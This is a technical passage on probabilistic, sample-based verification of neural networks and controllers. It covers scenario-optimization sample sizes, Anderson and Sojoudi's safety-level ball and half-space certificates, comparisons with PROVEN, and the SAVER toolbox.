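| Sampling time | 1 h 16 min | 52 min |
| Solving time | 23.6 s | 14.1 s |
| Coverage at 0 s | 0.9971 | 0.9977 |
| Coverage at 1.75 s | 0.9927 | 0.9971 |
| Coverage at 3.5 s | 0.9964 | 0.9961 |

Each simulation took about three seconds on one processor thread, so nearly all the time went into sampling. The analysis by Narvaez-Aroche and colleagues had taken 5.9 hours on a four-core workstation, although it covered 351 points in time and also bounded the controller's forces and torques.

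Each certificate applies to a single point in time. Together, the guarantees allow up to a 15 percent chance that a standing movement falls outside at least one of the three ellipsoids, though the measured coverages of the general ellipsoids imply a chance of no more than about 1.4 percent.

### Why the coverage exceeds the guarantee

The guarantee allowed 5 percent of new states to fall outside, but at most 0.73 percent did. Much of the gap arises because the average violation probability has to be far below 5 percent for the chance of exceeding 5 percent to be as small as one in a billion. The average is at most d/(N + 1), which is 27/1,511 or 1.8 percent for the general ellipsoid and 12/1,037 or 1.2 percent for the axis-aligned one. If the problem were fully supported, the violation probability would have a standard deviation of about 0.34 percentage points, and 5 percent would be more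 than nine standard deviations above the mean.

The measured violations are also well below these averages, probably because the ellipsoids had fewer support samples than the theorem allows. The average violation equals the average number of support samples among N + 1 outputs, divided by N + 1, according to the counting argument behind the bound. By this formula, the measured violations of the general ellipsoids correspond to about 4, 11 and 5 support samples instead of 27. These figures are rough because each comes from a single fitted ellipsoid.

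The number is probably low at the start of the movement because every simulated user begins at rest in the same posture, and only the position of the centre of mass differs from one body to another. The states then vary in two dimensions instead of six, and at most five points determine an ellipse in the plane. More generally, *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) states that the support set is significantly smaller than the number of variables in most problems. The bound is tighter for a box, because each of its 2n faces touches a sample. Unless one sample is extreme in several coordinates, there are 2n support samples and the bound on the average is exact.

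A more recent experiment shows a similar gap. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) used the same program to fit ellipses to 1,500 samples of a Duffing oscillator, a chaotic system with two states. With β = 10⁻⁹, the sample-size formula guarantees a violation probability of at most 2.7 percent. Testing the ellipses on 15,000 fresh samples lowered this upper bound to an average of 0.73 percent over 50 trials.

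### Possible outputs and unsafe ones

The goal in verification is often an outer approximation, a set that contains every possible output, because if no point in that set is unsafe, the system can't produce an unsafe output. An inner approximation contains only possible outputs, so an unsafe point inside it proves that the system can fail. Devonport and Arcak note that a set estimated from samples will generally be neither. Their norm ball can miss rare outputs, and because it is convex, it usually includes points that the system never produces. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) fits nonconvex sets, which can follow the outputs more closely.

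Methods that aim for an outer approximation do not always achieve one. Narvaez-Aroche and colleagues wanted boxes that contain every reachable state, which required limits on how much each parameter affects the states. They estimated these limits from 500 sampled parameter sets, and they acknowledge that the resulting boxes might not always be outer approximations. Unlike the scenario method, their analysis does not give a probability for that failure.

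The program also doesn't use the unsafe states. It minimizes the ellipsoid's volume subject only to constraints from the samples. If the ellipsoid overlaps the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only points that the system never reaches.

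## 2020–2022: choosing a ball that also proves safety

An ellipsoid that overlaps the unsafe region proves nothing about safety, but a different set around the same samples might avoid that region. Anderson and Sojoudi, who were also at Berkeley, therefore built the safety condition into the optimization. Their program computes a ball that contains the sampled outputs and stays as far as possible from the unsafe region, and the engineer chooses how much weight to give the ball's size. They began the work in 2020 and published the final version in 2022.

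### Three robustness levels

The program needs a numerical measure of safety. Anderson and Sojoudi give each output y a safety level

s(y) = aᵀy + b

where the vector a and the number b come from the safety requirement. An output is safe exactly when its safety level is nonnegative. If the taxiing aircraft's position estimate must never fall below −6 metres, the safety level is the estimate plus 6. For a classifier, it can be the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, which is negative when the network prefers the rival. If the requirement is a nonlinear function of the output, the engineer can treat that function as one more layer of the network.

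Anderson and Sojoudi then define three robustness levels:

- The deterministic level s* is the lowest safety level among all possible outputs.
- The approximate level ŝ(C) is the lowest safety level in a set C that stands in for the true set of outputs.
- The probabilistic level s̄(ε) is the largest number t for which P( s(f(X)) ≥ t ) ≥ 1 − ε.

Research on adversarial inputs uses the deterministic level, s*. If s* ≥ 0, every possible output is safe. But computing s* requires minimizing over the nonconvex output set, and a single unsafe output makes s* negative, however unlikely that output is. The probabilistic level, s̄(ε), leaves out the worst outputs as long as their total probability is at most ε. If s̄(ε) ≥ 0, a new output is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, which is what the engineer wants to prove. The probabilistic level is never lower than s*, and it equals s* when ε = 0.

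The earlier position estimate is 0 metres in 90 percent of cases and −10 or +10 metres in 5 percent each. Under the requirement above, the outputs 0, −10 and +10 have safety levels of 6, −4 and 16. The deterministic level is −4. For ε = 0.05 the probabilistic level is 6, because 95 percent of outputs reach at least that. The approximate level depends on the choice of C. The intervals from 0 to 10 and from −10 to 0 each contain 95 percent of the outputs, but the first has an approximate level of 6 and the second has −4. Both intervals have the same length, so an engineer who minimizes only size has no reason to prefer the one that proves safety.

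### Why an ε-cover gives a valid bound

Of the three levels, only the approximate one is easy to compute for a real network. Anderson and Sojoudi prove that it is a lower bound on the probabilistic level whenever C is an ε-cover, meaning that it contains the output with probability at least 1 − ε:

ŝ(C) ≤ s̄(ε)

The proof takes three steps. Every point in C has a safety level of at least ŝ(C), by definition. So whenever the output f(X) lands in C, its safety level is at least ŝ(C), and therefore

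P( s(f(X)) ≥ ŝ(C) ) ≥ P( f(X) ∈ C ) ≥ 1 − ε

So ŝ(C) satisfies the condition in the definition of s̄(ε). Since s̄(ε) is the largest number that does, it is at least ŝ(C).

The proof makes no assumption about the shape of C or about the network. It also allows C to leave out the worst outputs, so ŝ(C) can be higher than s*.

A nonnegative ŝ(C) certifies safety, but a negative one is inconclusive, so Anderson and Sojoudi search for the ε-cover with the highest ŝ(C). Because searching over all sets would be intractable, they restrict the search to a family of sets described by a few numbers, with norm balls as their main example.

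### The least safe point of a ball

For a norm ball, the approximate level has a simple formula. Every point in the ball with centre c and radius r can be written as c + rz, where z has length at most 1. Its safety level is aᵀc + b + r aᵀz, and only the last term varies within the ball. The lowest possible value of aᵀz is minus its highest possible value, because −z is in the unit ball whenever z is. The highest value is known as the dual norm of a:

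‖a‖* = max { aᵀz : ‖z‖ ≤ 1 }

The lowest safety level on the ball is therefore

ŝ(c, r) = aᵀc + b − r‖a‖*

It equals the safety level at the centre minus a penalty proportional to the radius.

El Ghaoui's *Hyper-Textbook* gives the most common dual norms. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values. For a = (3, 4), the penalty per unit of radius is therefore 5 for a disk. For a square with sides parallel to the axes, it is 3 + 4 = 7, because the square has a corner pointing towards the unsafe region. For the ellipse that reaches 2 metres in position and 10 degrees in heading, a requirement on position alone has a = (1, 0), and the dual norm of a is 2, the ellipse's reach in that direction.

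If the ball is Euclidean and a has length 1, the safety level at the centre is the distance from the centre to the boundary of the safe region, and the certificate succeeds exactly when that distance is at least the ball's radius.

### The sampled program

Anderson and Sojoudi draw N independent inputs, compute the outputs y₁, …, y_N and solve

maximize aᵀc + b − r‖a‖* − λ v(c, r) over c and r, subject to ‖yᵢ − c‖ ≤ r for i = 1, …, N

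Here v is a convex function that increases with the ball's volume, such as r², and λ ≥ 0 is a weight that the engineer chooses. With λ = 0, the program maximizes only the safety level. As λ grows, the size of the ball matters more, and in the limit the program finds the smallest ball, as Devonport and Arcak's does.

A standard solver can find the optimum, because the program maximizes a concave function over a convex set. The objective contains a minimum over the points of each ball, but the formula for ŝ replaces that minimum with an expression linear in c and r. The remaining term, −λv, is concave. The constraints are jointly convex in c and r, as they were for the smallest ball.

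Anderson and Sojoudi also give a condition under which other families of sets lead to a convex program. If we average the parameters of two sets in the family, every point of the resulting set must be the average of a point from each original set. The new set's lowest safety level is then at least the average of the two original sets' lowest levels, so the objective is concave. Norm balls satisfy the condition because a ball with the average centre and average radius consists exactly of such averages.

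For the ellipsoids ‖Ay − b‖₂ ≤ 1 of Devonport and Arcak, the lowest safety level is not concave in A and b when A is free. Take one output with safety level s(y) = y. The constraint |y − 2| ≤ 1 gives the interval from 1 to 3, and |3y − 2| ≤ 1 gives the interval from 1/3 to 1. Averaging the coefficients gives |2y − 2| ≤ 1, the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. Its lowest safety level is 0.5, which is below 2/3, the average of 1 and 1/3. An engineer who wants a certificate from an ellipsoid can avoid this problem by fixing its proportions and tilt in advance.

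Anderson and Sojoudi set the sample size with the explicit formula with the factor 2/ε, which makes the fitted ball an ε-cover with confidence 1 − β. Whenever the ball is an ε-cover, the inequality ŝ ≤ s̄(ε) holds, so the safety claim requires no extra samples and adds no risk. The safety condition changes which ball the program chooses but adds no decision variables.

### A larger disk that succeeds where the smallest fails

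Anderson and Sojoudi illustrate the effect of the safety term with a ReLU network that computes the same function as the toy network with the L-shaped outputs. Here the input is uniformly distributed on a diamond with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). The network leaves the upper half of the diamond unchanged and flattens the lower half onto the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0). The outputs fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), and half of them lie on its base.

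An output y is safe if its second coordinate is at least −0.5, so its safety level is s(y) = y₂ + 0.5. Every output of the network has a second coordinate of at least 0, which gives a safety level of at least 0.5. The network is therefore always safe, and a good method should be able to certify it.

With ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁵, the formula requires 291 samples. Anderson and Sojoudi fitted the smallest disk to their samples, but a substantial part of it lay in the unsafe region. They then solved their own program on the same samples, with v = r² and λ = 0.1. The resulting disk was larger but lay entirely in the safe region.

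They plot the two disks without giving coordinates, but a short derivation gives the disks' limits as the number of samples grows. In the limit, the samples fill the triangle, so a disk must contain all three corners. The smallest such disk has centre (1, 0) and radius 1. Its lowest point is (1, −1), where the safety level is −0.5, and about 20 percent of its area is unsafe. With 291 samples the disk is slightly smaller, but it still fails to prove safety.

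Now suppose the disk can move upwards. By symmetry, the best centre has the form (1, h). For h ≥ 0, the corners farthest from the centre are those on the base, so the radius must be at least √(1 + h²), and no larger radius is useful. The lowest safety level is then

ŝ = h − √(1 + h²) + 0.5

Moving the centre up by h increases the radius by less than h, so the bottom of the disk rises and the certificate improves. The size penalty λ(1 + h²) pulls in the opposite direction. Setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero gives

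1 − h/√(1 + h²) = 2λh

For λ = 0.1 the solution is h ≈ 1.18. The radius is about 1.55 and the lowest safety level about +0.13, so the disk certifies the network. It has 2.4 times the area of the smallest disk. Other values of λ give the following disks:

| λ | Height of centre h | Radius | Lowest safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest disk (λ → ∞) | 0 | 1 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 1.06 | −0.22 |
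| 4/15 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 1.55 | +0.13 |
| 0.001 | 6.26 | 6.34 | +0.42 |

The certificate succeeds for every λ up to 4/15. The true probabilistic level is 0.5 for any tolerance below one half, because half of the outputs have a safety level of exactly 0.5. The smallest disk therefore underestimates it by 1, while the disk for λ = 0.1 underestimates it by about 0.37.

### What happens as the size penalty vanishes

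As λ falls towards zero in this example, h grows without limit, approximately as (4λ)^(−1/3), and the safety level approaches 0.5 but never reaches it. When λ = 0, there is no best disk because raising the centre always improves the certificate slightly.

Something similar happens for Euclidean balls in general. Let u be the vector a scaled to length 1, so that it points directly away from the unsafe region. Start from any fixed point p and move the centre a distance t in the direction u. Suppose sample yᵢ lies a distance hᵢ from p in that direction and wᵢ to the side. Its distance from the centre is then

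√( (t − hᵢ)² + wᵢ² ) ≤ (t − hᵢ) + wᵢ² / (2(t − hᵢ))

for any t greater than hᵢ. The sideways distance contributes only the last term, which shrinks to zero as t grows. For large t, the radius therefore only has to be slightly more than t minus the smallest hᵢ, and the lowest safety level on the ball approaches the smallest sampled safety level:

ŝ → min s(yᵢ)

A ball that contains all the samples can't guarantee a higher safety level than that of the least safe sample. For any fixed ball, the penalty λr² goes to zero as λ does, so the safety levels of the program's solutions approach this same limit.

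A finite radius is sometimes enough. If one sample is strictly less safe than the others, a large enough ball can touch the boundary of safety levels at that sample and contain the rest. Every larger ball that touches the boundary there also contains the rest, so the program with λ = 0 has infinitely many solutions. If two different outputs tie for least safe, as on the base of the triangle, no Euclidean ball reaches the limit and the program has no solution.

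The scenario theorem requires a single solution, and Anderson and Sojoudi assume that one exists. With the penalty λr², any positive λ makes the solution unique for Euclidean balls. If two optimal balls had different radii, their average would score higher, since −r² is strictly concave. If they had the same radius but different centres, every sample would lie strictly inside the ball of that radius around the midpoint of the centres, so a smaller ball around that midpoint would still contain every sample. In practice, a very small λ keeps the solution unique and gives almost the same certificate as λ = 0.

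The limiting case gives almost no information about where the outputs lie. As the ball grows, its surface near the samples flattens into a plane, and the ball resembles a half-space containing everything on the safe side of the worst sample. An engineer who cares only about safety can use that half-space directly.

### A controller that loses connections

Anderson and Sojoudi tested the trade-off on a simulated network of ten connected components. Each component has one state and one control input, and the system runs for 20 time steps according to

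x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

The design comes from Gama and Sojoudi's *Graph Neural Networks for Distributed Linear-Quadratic Control* (2020). They studied controllers in which each component uses only information from components connected to it. Finding the best such controller is generally intractable, so they used a graph neural network, whose calculations follow the connections of a graph.

The connections enter through a support matrix S. Its entry in row i and column j can be nonzero only if components i and j are connected or i = j. Gama and Sojoudi placed the components at random in a plane, connected each one to its five nearest neighbours and used the adjacency matrix divided by its largest eigenvalue. Multiplying the states by S gives each component a weighted sum of its neighbours' states, and multiplying by S again brings in information from two connections away. The controller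 that Anderson and Sojoudi tested is

u = (I + S + S²) ReLU( ½ (I + S + S²) x )

so each component's control input depends on components up to four connections away. The weights ½ and 1 are fixed by hand, whereas Gama and Sojoudi trained theirs.

The random input in this experiment is the graph. Each connection drops out of the controller's support matrix with probability 0.2, while the physical system and its initial state stay the same. The output is the states of the first two components after 20 steps. The function f therefore includes the whole simulation, with 20 runs of the neural network, and the method treats it as a single black box.

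Safety required the first state to end no lower than −0.05. With ε = 0.05, β = 10⁻⁵ and a disk as the enclosing set, the formula gave a sample size of 581. Anderson and Sojoudi solved the program with v = r² for three values of λ, and each solution took about 15 seconds on a laptop.

They ran a similar test on a small network with tanh activations, two inputs and two outputs. One input varied uniformly between −1 and 2, the other between 0.4 and 0.6, and the first output had to be at least −3.7. With ε = 0.1 and the same β, they used 291 samples.

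| Experiment | No penalty | Mild penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-network controller | 0.0058 (λ = 0) | 0.0054 (λ = 1) | −0.0061 (λ = 100) |
| Small tanh network | 0.423 (λ = 0) | 0.419 (λ = 0.001) | −1.107 (λ = 1) |

For the controller, the level of 0.0058 means that, with 99.999 percent confidence, the first state ends at −0.0442 or higher in at least 95 percent of cases. The mild penalty lowers this bound only to −0.0446, and it replaces a disk that Anderson and Sojoudi call massively over-conservative with one that fits the outputs much more closely. The strong penalty gives an even smaller disk, but that disk crosses the safety limit, so it can't certify safety. The tanh network shows the same pattern, since the mild penalty causes a loss of about 1 percent and the strong one makes the certificate fail.

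A penalty of λ = 1 was mild for the controller and strong for the tanh network, partly because their outputs differ in scale. The safety level grows in proportion to the outputs, but r² grows with their square, so multiplying all outputs by ten makes the same λ ten times as strong. A value that works for one network is therefore a poor guide to what will work for another. Anderson and Sojoudi leave the best choice of λ as an open problem.

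An engineer can solve the program for several values on one set of samples and keep whichever ball looks best. With three values fixed in advance, the chance that at least one ball fails its tolerance is at most 3β, or 3 × 10⁻⁵ here.

### More than one safety condition

Real requirements often combine several conditions. In another test, Anderson and Sojoudi required the controller's first state to end between −0.05 and 0, which gives two safety levels, x₁ + 0.05 and −x₁. They solved a separate program for each condition and intersected the two disks.

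An output falls outside the intersection if it falls outside either disk, so each disk gets half of the allowed risk. If each disk misses a new output with probability at most ε/2, the intersection misses it with probability at most ε. Likewise, if each disk exceeds its ε/2 limit with probability at most β/2, the chance that at least one does is at most β. With ε/2 = 0.025 and β/2 = 5 × 10⁻⁶, the formula requires 1,217 samples per disk, or 2,434 in total.

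The disks for λ = 0 and λ = 1 certified both conditions, while those for λ = 100 crossed both limits. The intersection for λ = 100 was in a sense looser than the one for λ = 1, even though a larger λ gives smaller disks. This is probably because a strong penalty pulls both disks towards the smallest disk, so they nearly coincide and their intersection is almost a full disk. With a milder penalty, each disk moves away from its own safety limit, and they overlap in a narrower region.

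Anderson and Sojoudi note that the total number of samples required grows roughly with the square of the number of conditions. A classifier with ten classes has nine conditions, because the correct class must score higher than each of the other nine. For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁵, a single condition requires 901 samples, but nine conditions require 8,896 each, or 80,064 altogether. To reduce the total, Anderson and Sojoudi suggest replacing a complicated safe region with a simpler one inside it that has fewer sides.

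Many of these samples are unnecessary. Anderson and Sojoudi draw separate samples for each condition, but their bound on the combined risk is the sum of the individual risks, which is valid even when the failures are dependent. The engineer can therefore reuse one set of 1,217 samples for both of the controller's conditions, and one set of 8,896 for all nine of the classifier's.

A single ball can also cover all the conditions without any splitting. The engineer maximizes the lowest of the ball's safety levels, which is still a concave function of c and r, and the original 581 samples are enough for the controller. But one ball has to avoid every safety limit at once. For the controller, it would have to fit into a strip 0.05 wide, so its radius could be at most 0.025, and the second state would have to stay within the same small disk even though it has no limits. With two disks, each has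 to avoid only one side of the strip and can be as large as necessary in the other directions.

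## 2020–2022: certifying the safety level without a ball

An engineer who wants only a safety certificate can replace the ball with a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary. Anderson and Sojoudi treat this as a special case of their program, without the size penalty because every half-space has infinite volume.

### One variable instead of n + 1

If the boundary of the half-space is tilted relative to the boundary of the safe region, the half-space contains points with arbitrarily low safety levels and proves nothing. The only useful half-spaces are those of the form { y : s(y) ≥ t }, whose lowest safety level is t. This leaves a single decision variable, and the scenario program becomes

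maximize t subject to s(yᵢ) ≥ t for i = 1, …, N

with the solution

t = min s(yᵢ)

For a classifier, the safety level is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. The certificate is therefore the smallest sampled margin. The level certified by the ball program approaches the same number as its size penalty goes to zero. In the earlier triangle example, the smallest sampled level is almost certain to be 0.5, the true probabilistic level, whereas the disk for λ = 0.1 certified only 0.13.

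The guarantee has a short proof that doesn't need the scenario theorem. By the definition of s̄(ε), a new output has a safety level above s̄(ε) with probability at most 1 − ε. The smallest of N independent samples exceeds s̄(ε) only if all of them do, so

P( min s(yᵢ) > s̄(ε) ) ≤ (1 − ε)^N

This is the binomial sum for d = 1. For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁵, 225 samples are enough, however many outputs the network has. Anderson and Sojoudi use the looser explicit formula, (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), which gives 501. With a ball, the corresponding formula gives 581 samples for two outputs and 40,501 for a thousand.

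Checking several safety conditions doesn't require more samples either. For a classifier with ten classes, the engineer can use the lowest of each output's nine margins as its safety level. There is still only one variable, so the same 225 samples cover all nine rival classes.

A half-space, however, gives almost no information about where the outputs fall. For the taxiing aircraft, it could show that the position estimate is rarely below −4 metres, but it would set no upper limit on the estimate and no limit on the heading. A ball is also easier to reuse, because once it is an ε-cover, the engineer can check any number of new safety conditions against it without further risk, whereas the half-space certifies only the condition it was computed for.

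The certificate succeeds exactly when every sampled output is safe, and testing for that is an old idea. Anderson and Sojoudi compared their method with one that R. R. Zakrzewski proposed in 2004, which assumes in advance that all failure probabilities are equally likely. Zakrzewski's method requires (1/ε) ln(1/β) − 1 safe samples, or 230 in this example. The short proof above supports the same conclusion with 225 samples and without that assumption. The two methods necessarily certified the same share of inputs in every experiment, because a single unsafe sample makes either one fail. The smallest margin also measures how safe the outputs are.

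### PROVEN's bound from the network's weights

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) computes the same kind of bound using the network's weights, without drawing samples. It assumes that the noisy input lies in a ball of radius ρ around the clean input x̄, meaning that the noise changes each coordinate by at most ρ.

PROVEN first finds an affine function wᵀx + v that is no higher than the margin anywhere in this input ball. Methods for computing such functions already existed in research on adversarial inputs. It then bounds the probability that the affine function takes a low value. If the noise is independent across coordinates and symmetric around zero, Hoeffding's inequality gives

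P( margin > t ) ≥ 1 − exp( −(μ − t)² / (2ρ²‖w‖₂²) )

for any t up to μ = wᵀx̄ + v, the value of the affine function at the clean input. Setting the right-hand side to 1 − ε gives the certified margin:

t = μ − ρ‖w‖₂ √(2 ln(1/ε))

In the worst case, the same affine function falls to μ − ρ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For ε = 0.001, the square root is about 3.7. If an image has 784 pixels and all the weights are equal in size, ‖w‖₁ is 28 times ‖w‖₂, so the worst-case penalty is about 7.5 times the probabilistic one. The resulting bound holds with certainty, so it has no β.

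However, the affine function must stay below the margin at every point of the input ball, and it becomes looser as the ball grows. Weng and colleagues tested the method on networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For a 3×[1024] network, which has three layers of 1,024 neurons, worst-case analysis certified an average radius of 0.02397. PROVEN raised this to 0.03524 for a probability of 99.99 percent. Lowering the required probability to 5 percent raised the radius only to 0.03601, so almost all of the remaining limit came from the affine function.

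In 2022, Anderson and Sojoudi treated PROVEN as the state of the art, but later methods give tighter bounds. For example, the bounds in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) converge to the true output distribution as their resolution increases.

### Searching for the largest input ball

The smallest margin can also help find the largest ball of noisy input images that a network tolerates. In their 2020 preprint, Anderson and Sojoudi report that, for MNIST classifiers with uniform noise, their sampling method certified a radius nearly 50 times as large as the existing state-of-the-art method could.

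An engineer can search for such a radius by bisection. Each round tests the midpoint of an interval of candidate radii on fresh noisy images. If the smallest margin is nonnegative, the search continues in the upper half of the interval. Otherwise, it continues in the lower half.

Such a search lowers the overall confidence because each round is a separate test that can wrongly certify a radius. With K rounds, the chance of at least one wrong certificate can be as high as Kβ. At β = 10⁻⁵, twenty rounds guarantee only 99.98 percent confidence, compared with 99.999 percent for one round.

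The engineer can correct for this by fixing the maximum number of rounds, K, in advance and using β/K in each. For ε = 0.001 and 20 rounds, this raises the exact requirement from 11,508 samples per round to 14,502. The explicit formula is loose enough that the 25,026 samples it gives for a single test already cover the correction. With that many samples, the chance of a wrong certificate is at most 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ per round, or 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ over 20 rounds.

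A certified radius for random noise also guarantees less than an adversarial one. If an adversarial certificate shows that no image within 0.05 of the clean image is misclassified, it also covers every image within 0.02. But a low error rate for noise spread over a large ball doesn't guarantee a low rate over a smaller ball, because the misclassified images may be concentrated near the clean one.

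### Comparing the bounds at a fixed radius

In the 2022 paper, Anderson and Sojoudi instead fixed the radius and compared their certified margins with PROVEN's. They used pretrained networks from the PROVEN project, ten randomly selected images and a randomly chosen rival class for each image. The noise was uniform over the input ball, and β was 10⁻⁵. For the 3×[1024] MNIST network and ε = 0.001, the average bounds were:

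| Input radius | PROVEN | Smallest sampled margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 68.87 | 36.86 |
| 0.024 | 44.14 | 35.97 |
| 0.05 | −111.09 | 34.32 |
| 0.1 | −729.24 | 31.10 |
| 0.5 | −6,872.3 | 6.89 |

At a radius of 0.1, PROVEN's bound is far too low to certify anything, while the sampled margin is still close to its value at 0.01. Sampling is also faster at this radius, taking 2.3 seconds compared with PROVEN's 3.1.

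The averages can hide failures. At a radius of 0.5 the average sampled margin is positive, but according to the accompanying technical report by Anderson and Sojoudi, only 80 percent of the images received a certificate.

The pattern was similar for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. At a radius of 0.005, PROVEN's bound was −1,056.85 and the smallest sampled margin was 32.98. But for randomly generated linear classifiers, the two methods gave similar bounds and failed at the same radii. At a radius of 0.1, the bound was 1.40 with PROVEN and 1.56 with sampling. The margin of a linear classifier is affine, so PROVEN loses nothing in its first step. This supports the explanation that its affine functions cause the very low bounds on deep networks.

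Anderson and Sojoudi also tested DeepPAC, which learns an affine approximation of the margin from samples. The approximation has a coefficient for every input and rival class, so DeepPAC would need about 14 million samples for an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.001, whereas taking the smallest sampled margin needs 25,026. They therefore compared the two methods on a network with only two inputs. The bounds were similar for small amounts of noise, but at a radius of 0.4 only the smallest sampled margin still certified the network on average.

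### A discrepancy at small radii

At a radius of 0.01, PROVEN's bound of 68.87 is almost twice the smallest sampled margin. PROVEN's bound can validly be the higher one, because both are lower bounds on the probabilistic level, and about 25 of the 25,026 samples are expected to fall below that level when ε = 0.001. But PROVEN's bound is never higher than μ, and μ is never higher than the margin of the clean image, so if both columns describe the same images and rival classes, the clean images must have an average margin of at least 68.87.

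The sampled margins imply a much lower figure. They fall almost linearly with the radius, and a straight line through the first two values gives 37.5 at radius zero, where there is no noise. The results for ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, which use only 251 and 101 samples, also lead to 37.5. With a clean margin of 37.5, PROVEN's bound could exceed the smallest sampled margin by at most about 0.6, but the reported difference is 32.

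The two columns therefore probably describe different images, rival classes or definitions of the margin. The same discrepancy appears in the other three MNIST networks with ReLU activations and in the CIFAR-10 network, where PROVEN's bound at the smallest radius is 1.5 to 1.8 times the sampled one. The random rival classes may have been drawn separately for each method, or one program may have used a random rival and the other the closest one. Anderson and Sojoudi describe PROVEN as tighter at small radii and don't discuss the discrepancy. The technical report also lists a certified share of 62.5 percent for one network, which is impossible with ten images, so the number of images may have varied too.

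The table therefore doesn't establish which method is tighter at small radii, but the result at large radii is much more secure. As the radius grows from 0.01 to 0.1, PROVEN's bound falls by almost 800, while the smallest sampled margin falls by less than 6. The clean margins differ by about 30, which can't explain a gap of 760 at a radius of 0.1.

### Certificates beyond the adversarial radius

Two of the MNIST networks, with two and three layers of 20 neurons, were small enough for Anderson and Sojoudi to compute the exact adversarial radius, the distance to the nearest input that fools the network. Using mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimization method, they found an average radius of about 0.07. Yet for ε = 0.001, sampling certified all the tested images on both networks at a larger radius, 0.1.

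These results are consistent. On average, the larger ball contains misclassified images, but the certificate allows them to make up to 0.1 percent of its volume. The network can also be right when the noise exceeds 0.07. With uniform noise of radius 0.1, the chance that all 784 pixels change by less than 0.07 is 0.7^784, or about 4 × 10⁻¹²², so practically every sampled image was farther from the clean image than the nearest misclassified image was.

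An attacker can lower the margin much more than random noise of the same radius can, because the attacker can change every pixel in the direction that lowers it, while independent random changes mostly cancel out. For a linear margin with 784 weights of equal size w, an attacker can lower it by 784wρ, while uniform noise of radius ρ changes it by a standard deviation of only about 16wρ. For a network that may face an attacker, the relevant limit is still 0.07.

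## 2024: a fixed centre and the largest sampled distance

If a ball's centre is fixed before sampling, only the radius is unknown. The ball then needs no more samples than a half-space, but it still localizes the output. The SAVER toolbox of Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues uses this approach and extends it to other shapes. The user supplies a set, such as a ball or a polytope (a region with flat faces). The toolbox tests whether the network's output is likely enough to fall inside the set and calculates how far the boundary would have to move to reach the desired probability.

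### Signed distance

SAVER describes a set C by its signed distance function g. For an output y, g(y) is the distance from y to C if y lies outside C, and minus the distance from y to the nearest point outside C if y lies inside. Negative values therefore mean that the output is inside C, which is the opposite of the sign convention for safety levels.

For a ball with centre c and radius r₀, the signed distance is

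g(y) = ‖y − c‖ − r₀

The set { y : g(y) ≤ θ } is C with its boundary moved outwards by θ, or inwards if θ is negative. SAVER looks for the smallest θ that satisfies the chance constraint, and its scenario program is

minimize θ subject to g(yᵢ) ≤ θ for i = 1, …, N

with the solution θ* = max g(yᵢ). For a ball, the new radius is

r₀ + θ* = max ‖yᵢ − c‖

so the starting radius cancels out. The three outputs in the earlier example lay at distances 0.4, 1.1 and 0.7 from the centre. With a starting radius of 1, their signed distances are −0.6, 0.1 and −0.3, and the program enlarges the ball by 0.1. With a starting radius of 2, it shrinks the ball by 0.9. The radius is 1.1 either way.

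The smallest sampled safety level from Anderson and Sojoudi's half-space method is a special case. If C is the half-space of safe outputs, the Euclidean signed distance is −s(y)/‖a‖₂, so the least safe sample has the largest signed distance.

The program is convex for any set C, even one with holes or several separate pieces, because θ enters each constraint linearly and the signed distances are constants in the optimization. If C isn't a ball, though, moving its boundary can change its shape. For example, enlarging a square by a Euclidean distance θ rounds its corners.

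### Testing a set and resizing it

The algorithm computes N, draws N inputs, runs the network on each, calculates the signed distances and returns the largest, θ*. This distance is used for both of SAVER's tasks. If θ* ≤ 0, every sampled output lies in C, so C passes the test, and the engineer can also shrink it by |θ*|. If θ* > 0, at least one sampled output lies outside C, and the engineer can enlarge C by θ*. Using the result for both tasks adds no risk, because whenever θ* ≤ 0 and the resized set meets its tolerance, the original set contains the resized one and so meets the tolerance too.

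A set that fails the test may still satisfy the chance constraint, because a single sample outside the set is enough to fail it. With a tolerance of 0.1 percent, SAVER draws 12,510 samples. A set that misses only one output in 10,000 has a tenth of the allowed miss rate, but the chance that it contains all 12,510 samples is 0.9999^12,510, or about 29 percent, so it fails the test about 71 percent of the time.

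In localization, a larger ball is still a valid description of where the outputs fall, though a less precise one. But in certification, if C is a safety requirement, enlarging it doesn't make the added points safe, and θ* only measures how far the engineer would have to relax the requirement.

### The exact sample size for one variable

Let D be the signed distance of a new output, and let q be the smallest number for which P(D ≤ q) ≥ 1 − ε. The resized set meets its tolerance exactly when θ* ≥ q, so it fails only if all N sampled distances are below q. As in the proof for the half-space, each independent sample does this with probability at most 1 − ε, so

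P( the resized set fails its tolerance ) ≤ (1 − ε)^N

and N samples suffice when (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, which means

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln( 1/(1 − ε) )

If D has a continuous distribution, it falls below q with probability exactly 1 − ε, and the bound becomes an equality. So no smaller N works for every network and input distribution. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* gives the same rule for the largest sampled value of any function.

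SAVER instead uses Devonport and Arcak's formula with d = 1, which requires almost twice as many samples. At β = 0.001, the numbers are:

| Tolerance ε | Exact rule | SAVER's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6,905 | 12,510 |
| 0.01 | 688 | 1,251 |
| 0.1 | 66 | 126 |

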